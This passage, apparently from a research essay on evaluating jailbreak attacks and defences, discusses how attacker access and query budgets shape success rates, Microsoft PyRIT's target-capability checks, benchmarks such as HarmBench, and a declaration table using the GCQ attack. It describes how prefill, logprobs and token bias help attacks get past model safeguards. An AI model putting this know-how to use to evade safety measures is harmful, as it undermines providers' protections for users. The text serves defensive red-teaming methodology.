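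The competition is less useful for judging how much people outperform automated search. Participants collectively succeeded on all 29 shared test cases, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries. But the participants' figure pools the separate efforts of many people, and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, one did better than the search, at 75%, and two did worse.

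The automated results also depend on the model behind the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, which resisted the search better than the other models, it succeeded on 75% of cases without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The researchers think a larger budget would raise these rates, and conclude that prompting defences such as Spotlighting add no robustness. That fits the results on the other three models, where Spotlighting made almost no difference. On GPT-5 Mini, though, the choice of cases alone can't easily explain a drop of 28 points over 80 cases. The drop could reflect a real but limited benefit, or an unlucky run of a search whose results vary a great deal.

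### What one result implies about another

The partial order of capability profiles shows which conclusions can carry over from one level of access to another. Let $s_a(C,b)$ be the success rate of a particular attack $a$ by an attacker with permissions $C$ and budget $b$, and let $s^*$ be the rate for the best possible attack. If $C'$ includes everything in $C$, and $b'$ is at least as large as $b$, then

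$$s_a(C,b) \;\leq\; s^*(C,b) \;\leq\; s^*(C',b')$$

This restates the worst-case argument for white-box tests in terms of success rates and extends it to budgets, since an attacker can leave part of a budget unused just as they can ignore extra permissions.

*An attacker with more access can do at least as well as one with less.* If a text-only attack succeeds on 60% of requests, the best attack with logprobs must succeed on at least 60%, apart from sampling error. This applies only when the target is the same. Repeating a text-only attack on a model's downloaded weights may give a different result if the hosted version had a different system prompt.

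*Failure with less access doesn't show that an attack with more access would fail.* A low value of $s_a$ puts no upper limit on either of the other terms. In tests by Qi and colleagues, for example, Llama 2 7B Chat refused almost every harmful instruction but often complied after a short prefill. The same applies to query budgets, so the search that failed on many GPT-5 Mini cases within 800 queries doesn't show what 8,000 would achieve.

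*Attacks with equal success rates can differ in strength if they need different access.* GCG and the RL attack did about equally well against RPO, but GCG needed the weights. The RL attack can be used against more targets, because it also runs on services that return scores but keep their weights private. When neither attack's required access includes the other's, as with prefill and logprobs, equal success rates don't show which is stronger.

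The direction is reversed for defences. Suppose two defences each let through 10% of attacks, one against attackers with the weights and the other against text-only attackers. The first result is more impressive if both research teams tried equally hard to break the defence, but a success rate doesn't measure how hard they tried.

Testing a defence at one access level supports claims about it only at that level and below, and only against the attacks tried. The claims can extend to lower levels because attackers there have no options that the tested attackers lacked. But the testers may not have used all those options, so a failed white-box attack can't establish the worst case. An attack can even improve when it loses information, as GCG did in one test by Chen and colleagues when they removed the gradient.

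Researchers can also exclude attacks that an access level would normally allow. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* gives its white-box attackers full access to the model's parameters but rules out prefill and fine-tuning. The stated aim is to study failures that come from the model's own behaviour, which is reasonable. But anyone who downloads the weights can use prefill and fine-tuning, so a model that is robust in this test may not be robust as an open-weight release. It also may not be robust on a hosted service that accepts prefill, even though attackers there have far less access overall.

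Claims about a defence should also name the model it protected. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), paraphrasing each prompt before it reached the model cut the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 45% to 5%. On Mistral 7B, the rate was 50% without the defence and 60% with it. These figures are provisional because they come from a rule-based judge, and the ranking of models in the same tests changed with how success was measured.

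### An invented comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Attack A is a search that uses logprobs to improve a prompt, and attack B has an attacker model revise prompts after reading the replies. One team reports an 80% success rate for A with logprobs and 5,000 queries per request. Another reports 60% for B with text-only access and 50 queries per request. Both teams used the same 100 requests, target and judge. A third team then runs both attacks under all four combinations of access and query budget.

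| Access (invented data) | Queries per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | 5,000 | 80% (published) | 72% |
| Logprobs | 50 | 35% | 60% |
| Text-only | 5,000 | 22% | 72% |
| Text-only | 50 | 4% | 60% (published) |

Attack A leads attack B by 20 points in the published figures. When both have text-only access and 50 queries, B leads 60% to 4%, because A has to estimate its scores from repeated replies and runs out of queries almost immediately. B doesn't use log-probabilities, so its results don't change when the target stops returning them.

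A keeps its lead only when both attackers have logprobs and 5,000 queries, and then by just eight points, which could easily be chance with 100 requests. The published 20-point difference therefore came mostly from the attackers' resources.

The full table would also help the provider decide what to restrict. If it stopped returning logprobs, A's success rate would fall from 80% to 22%, but attackers could switch to B, so the highest success rate would fall only to 72%. A test that included only A would therefore make the defence look much more effective than it is. Also limiting each attacker to 50 queries would reduce the highest rate to 60%, if the provider could stop people from opening new accounts.

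## Declaring capabilities in papers and testing tools

A capability profile is useful only if someone writes it down. Researchers could include one in each paper, and their attack software could check it automatically. At least one widely used tool already does part of this.

### How PyRIT matches attacks to targets

Microsoft's *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI) is an open-source toolkit that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. It treats anything that can receive a prompt as a target, including commercial models, chat pages operated through a browser, and file storage. Many attacks can run on many of these targets, so PyRIT needs a way to determine which pairings are possible.

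In Microsoft's May 2026 guide *Target Capabilities*, every target has a declaration of what it supports. The guide's examples use six yes-or-no flags for multi-turn conversations, editable history, system prompts, multi-part messages and two kinds of structured output. The declaration also lists the combinations of text, images and other media that the target accepts and returns.

An attack declares its requirements in the same terms. When the user sets up the attack, PyRIT checks that the target's declared capabilities include everything the attack requires. In one example, an attack needs several turns and editable history, and the target supports neither. PyRIT raises an error that names both missing features before it sends any prompts. The mismatch therefore uses no queries, and nobody can later count it as an attack that the target resisted.

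The media check requires the target to accept the combination of media an attack sends, not just each type separately. For example, if an attack has to send text and an image together, a target that accepts them only in separate messages would fail.

PyRIT has ready-made capability declarations for some well-known models. GPT-5's includes support for replies that follow a fixed schema, while GPT-4o's does not. For models it doesn't recognise, PyRIT uses the default for that type of interface. In the guide, an invented model name receives the same flags as GPT-4o, including editable history. Users can override these defaults, and should do so for any service whose behaviour they haven't checked.

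### Adapting the attack or stopping

By default, PyRIT stops with an error when a target lacks a feature. It can instead adapt the conversation, but only for two of the flags. If the target doesn't support system prompts, PyRIT merges the system prompt into the user's message. If the target accepts only single messages, PyRIT writes out the earlier turns as a labelled transcript and sends it with the new question. In the guide's example, three short messages about capital cities become one.

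Adaptation lets a test run on more targets, but it also changes the attack. The chat template normally marks the model's earlier replies as its own, but the adapted version quotes them inside the user's message, where the model may treat them differently. A low success rate could mean that the target resisted the attack or that the adaptation weakened it. The merged system prompt has a similar problem, because it loses the extra weight models give to the system turn.

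PyRIT never adapts an attack that needs editable history. Microsoft explains that whether history can be edited depends on the interface, and that a service that stores the conversation lets customers only add to it. Microsoft's Copilot works this way when PyRIT reaches it over a live connection. According to Microsoft, Copilot's servers hold the history, and there appears to be no supported way to change it.

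A tester could still paste an altered transcript into a new conversation, much as PyRIT does when it flattens several turns into one. But the model would then receive the transcript as text from the user rather than as turns that the template attributes to the model. This would change any attack that relies on the model accepting an invented reply as its own.

A declaration also has to specify which component each requirement applies to. Microsoft's *Prompt Targets*, which describes PyRIT's earlier scheme, lists PAIR and TAP among the attacks that often need a target with editable history, although the published PAIR loop needs only text from the model under attack. The requirement may come from PyRIT's own version of these attacks, or from the attacker model, which has to keep track of earlier attempts. PyRIT calls both models "targets". Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* distinguishes the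 model under attack from the "adversarial target" that writes the prompts and the scorer that decides whether they worked. Declarations should make the same distinction, or readers could wrongly conclude that PAIR can't run against an ordinary chat window.

### What a live probe shows

A declaration can be wrong, especially when a company puts its own software between the customer and the model. PyRIT can therefore test a live service. For each of five capability flags, it sends a small request and records the capability as supported if the service accepts the request. By default, it waits up to 30 seconds for a reply and retries once after a temporary error.

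An accepted request doesn't show that the feature worked. A service might accept a system prompt and then discard it, and PyRIT would still report system prompts as supported. The guide warns about this problem, which also occurs in its own demonstration. There, a stand-in for the live service answers "ok" to every request, and PyRIT reports that the target can produce structured output and follow a fixed schema, although "ok" does neither.

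An overloaded service could fail a PyRIT test for a feature it supports, so Microsoft isn't quite right to call the results an upper bound on what the target supports. PyRIT has no test for editable history and copies the declared value into the results, so the final list includes both tested features and ones that were only declared. Users decide whether to adopt this list after comparing it with the original declaration.

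A better test would check whether a capability affects the model's output. To check a system prompt, a tester could put a random word in it and ask the model to repeat the word. A correct answer would show that the text reached the model, though not that the model gives it priority over the user's message. To check token bias, the tester could favour a word and see whether it appears more often. Such tests need more queries than PyRIT's, and a result for one combination of settings may not hold for another.

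### Permissions without a flag

None of the flags in the guide's examples covers logprobs, prefill, token bias, feedback from a safety filter, or gradients. An attack that needs any of these could pass PyRIT's check and then fail on its first request.

No flag covers prefill exactly, and the closest is editable history. Recent Claude models accept an invented assistant turn earlier in the conversation but return an error if the request ends with one. A prefill attack that declared editable history as its requirement would therefore match these models, even though they reject prefill.

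PyRIT can work with filters and open models, but its flags don't fully describe either. It can send text directly to Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier that detects jailbreak attempts, so a tester can measure that filter separately. The flags don't indicate whether someone attacking a complete service would see the filter's decision. PyRIT can also download an open model and run it on the tester's computer, which gives the tester access to the weights, but the flags still describe the model as a chat service.

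These gaps matter less for PyRIT's main purpose, because most of its attacks send prompts and read replies, and a flag that no attack checks would be of little use to PyRIT's users. The flags are less adequate as a record of the attacker's access.

That record is incomplete for another reason. Microsoft's *pyrit.models*, a technical reference from June 2026, states that the identity PyRIT stores for a target doesn't include its capabilities. To group results by target, PyRIT uses the underlying model and two sampling settings, and ignores the service's address. This helps when comparing the same model across deployments, but if one deployment has a filter or accepts token biases and another doesn't, the stored identity won't show the difference. Saving the declaration with each result would fix this with little extra work, since PyRIT already has it when the run begins.

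### Other testing tools and benchmarks

Commercial tools require users to declare different parts of the profile. Users of Palo Alto Networks' AI Red Teaming have to specify whether the service they are testing stores the conversation itself or needs the full history with every request (*Context-Aware Attack Testing with Multi-Turn Capabilities*). This is similar to PyRIT's distinction between editable and fixed history, but AI Red Teaming uses the information to manage the conversation, not to rule out attacks.

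The tool also has a switch for multi-turn attacks, which is off by default according to Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations*. If a report lists no successful multi-turn attacks, the target may have resisted them, or nobody may have turned them on.

Dreadnode's *Release Notes* (2026) announced white-box attacks, including the GCG family, for its testing platform in October. The user has to supply an open-weight model as a surrogate, so "white-box" here describes access to the surrogate, not to the target. Because the surrogate is a separate input, a tester could at least record it in a report.

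Techniques also move between tools. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* notes that PyRIT 1.0.0 adopted some from garak, another open testing tool. If each technique came with a list of its requirements, the next tool's developers would not have to work them out again.

Benchmarks provide shared requests and attack methods, but the methods can need very different access. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) examined six public benchmarks. HarmBench's 18 attack methods include GCG, PAIR, hand-written jailbreaks and plain requests, while JailbreakBench includes GCG and PAIR on 100 requests. Averaging over all the methods in either benchmark would mix attacks that need a model's weights with attacks that need only a text box. Separate results for each method are more informative, particularly alongside the name of the model whose weights GCG used.

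Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid by four goals and six kinds of defence that an attack can bypass. The grid doesn't record what access an attack needs. GCG is in the column for attacks that disguise the request, because its finished suffix can get past an input filter. Plain encoding tricks that anyone can type are in the same column.

Iyer and colleagues count only six of their 507 attack types as needing white-box access or physical access to hardware, but their taxonomy also includes 26 types of gradient-based search. Both figures can be correct because they classify a search method by the prompt it produces. Their count covers the access an attacker needs to use the finished attack and leaves out the access needed to develop it.

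They also used the grid to look for gaps in testing. HarmBench and two benchmarks for AI agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered at most 6 of the 24 cells. No benchmark tested attacks that try to make a service slow, expensive or unavailable. These gaps are probably real, but some details are unreliable. The paper claims that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but its table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. The paper also lists one of those cells as a gap in the published literature.

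### Twenty-nine names for one attack

The study's evidence on attack names is more useful for developing a shared vocabulary. Iyer and colleagues had a language model extract every attack mention from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. They combined 6,366 mentions into 2,521 groups, using software and more than 50 hand-made lists of equivalent names. GCG appeared in 376 papers under 29 names, and AutoDAN appeared in 259 papers under 11 names.

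Some of the 29 names for GCG are probably abbreviations or small differences in wording, so the figure doesn't mean that researchers invented the attack 29 times. The study's main accuracy check also supports the figure only indirectly. Human reviewers judged 92% of 200 classifications correct, but they were checking whether each attack was in the right category, not whether two names belonged to the same attack. Even if the true number is somewhat lower, a researcher who searched for one name could miss many relevant results.

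Iyer and colleagues recommend standard identifiers for attacks. These would help people find results, but people couldn't determine from a name alone what access an attack needs. GCG has versions with and without gradients, and "AutoDAN" can mean either of two methods. The identifiers would be more useful if each one referred to a particular version of an attack with its own set of requirements.

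### A declaration a paper could print

The whole declaration could fit in a short table, like the one below for GCQ, the attack by Hayase and colleagues that makes a model produce an exact string. The right-hand column describes their main experiment, which limited spending to 10 cents per string.

| Entry | What to state | GCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Model, version, interface and system prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, through OpenAI's developer interface |
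| Date | When the tests took place | Before OpenAI's interface change of March 2024 |
| Prior knowledge | What the attacker knew at the start | The exact string wanted, and how the model splits it into tokens |
| Read access during development | Everything the search used | The five likeliest logprobs |
| Write access during development | Everything the search could set | Prompt and token bias |
| Read access at final use | What the attacker needs to see | Generated text |
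| Write access at final use | What the attacker needs to send | Prompt |
| Surrogates and helper models | Each model, its role and the access to it | Mistral 7B, which ranked candidate prompts |
| Safety filters | Any filter, and any feedback from it | The attack used no filter feedback; an outsider can't rule out a hidden filter |
| Judge | Who or what decided that an attempt succeeded | Exact match with the wanted string |
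| Query budget | The limit, and what counts as a query | Up to 10 cents of requests per string |
| Compute budget | Work done outside the target | 8,192 prompts scored on the surrogate at each step |
| Emulated features | Anything the attacker reconstructed or approximated | Logprobs missing from the top five, recovered with token bias |

The separate rows for development and final use show that creating a new prompt takes logprobs, token bias and a surrogate, while using a finished one takes only a way to send it to the same model. The label "black-box" would not show this difference. If OpenAI had withdrawn logprobs altogether, it would have hindered people who wanted new prompts without affecting those who already had one.

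The last row matters because GCQ needs two features, token bias and logprobs, to work together. After OpenAI separated them in March 2024, the cheap version of GCQ would have failed, but a tool with one flag for each feature would still have approved the attack, and a live probe like PyRIT's would have found that the service accepted both requests. A declaration should therefore list the requirement as a token bias that affects the logprobs.

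The date in the table is inferred from the features the attack relied on. Hayase and colleagues could give the actual dates and the number of requests each string took. A spending limit is a fair measure of cost, but prices change, and a provider that limits requests needs to know how many the attack used.

A paper about a defence can use the same table to describe the attackers the defence was tested against. It should also list anything the researchers assumed those attackers didn't know, such as a secret key or the design of a detector. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the defence would still work if attackers learned this information.

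### Objections

A study of 11 attacks on five models would need 55 thirteen-row tables, one for each pairing, and most entries would repeat. The researchers could instead print the requirements once for each attack and the permissions once for each target, which makes 16 short lists plus notes on any exceptions. Testing software could fill in many of these lists.

Attack development is harder to document. A researcher who spent two weeks trying prompts by hand may not have counted them, and saying so would be better than giving a precise-looking estimate. "Not recorded" should be an acceptable entry, since readers would then at least know not to treat the final number of queries as the total effort.

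Interfaces also change quickly, and so do the tools that describe them. PyRIT's documentation from March 2026 sorted targets into two types according to whether users could edit the conversation. By May, separate flags had replaced the two types. Rubinlake dates version 1.0.0, which reorganised the software again, to 24 July and version 1.1.0 to 4 September. PyRIT has since reached version 1.2.1, so the flags described above may already be out of date.

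Providers can change their interfaces, but a declaration is still worth including if it is dated, because it remains a correct description of the test. Declarations in testing software need more maintenance because people rely on them to decide what will run today. Retesting before each major evaluation would catch some changes, provided that the test checked whether requests had the intended effect and not just whether they were accepted.

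False precision is a more serious problem. A completed table looks equally reliable in every row, even if the researchers measured one entry, copied another from the provider's website and guessed a third. Two attacks with identical tables might also seem evenly matched even though one team spent far longer improving its method. Marking each entry as tested, documented or assumed would help with the first problem but not the second, because skill and persistence have no good unit of measurement.

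Declaring ordinary access gives attackers little help, though companies might object that it reveals how they defend their systems. Anyone with an account can find out whether a service returns logprobs or accepts a prefill, so publishing the answer saves an attacker a few minutes. Publishing a filter's threshold or the pattern that triggers a ban could help attackers more, because customers can't look these up and attackers could use them to stay just below the limit.

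A public declaration can usually leave out such details. For example, it can state that testers saw the filter's numerical score without printing the threshold, or give the number of queries they made without the number that would have led to a ban. The query count still shows that the provider tolerated at least that many. When outside evaluators have special access, they could publish the type of access and give the full configuration only to the company and, where appropriate, a regulator. Readers would then have to trust part of the result without being able to check it, which is a real drawback but probably an acceptable one for filters against weapons instructions.

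### What a declaration can't detect

Researchers can leave a capability out of their declaration because they have always had it, such as the ability to make the model continue a partial reply. Publishing the attack's code and request logs would let others compare the access it used with what the paper declares. The code and logs would not reveal failed runs that the researchers left out, or prompts they had already tuned on the same test questions.

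Researchers cannot declare what a provider hides from them. A company might update a model without changing its name, send some requests to a different model, or apply stricter filters to certain accounts. Two teams could then publish identical declarations but test different systems. Researchers might detect a large change by repeating a fixed set of harmless requests before and after an experiment, but they could easily miss a small one.

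Some permissions also allow more than anyone realises when they write the declaration. Before researchers recovered the widths of OpenAI's models, a table listing logprobs and token bias would have been accurate, but few readers would have realised that an attacker could use them to measure a secret part of the model. When somebody finds a new use for a set of features, a complete list lets researchers identify which earlier targets were exposed.
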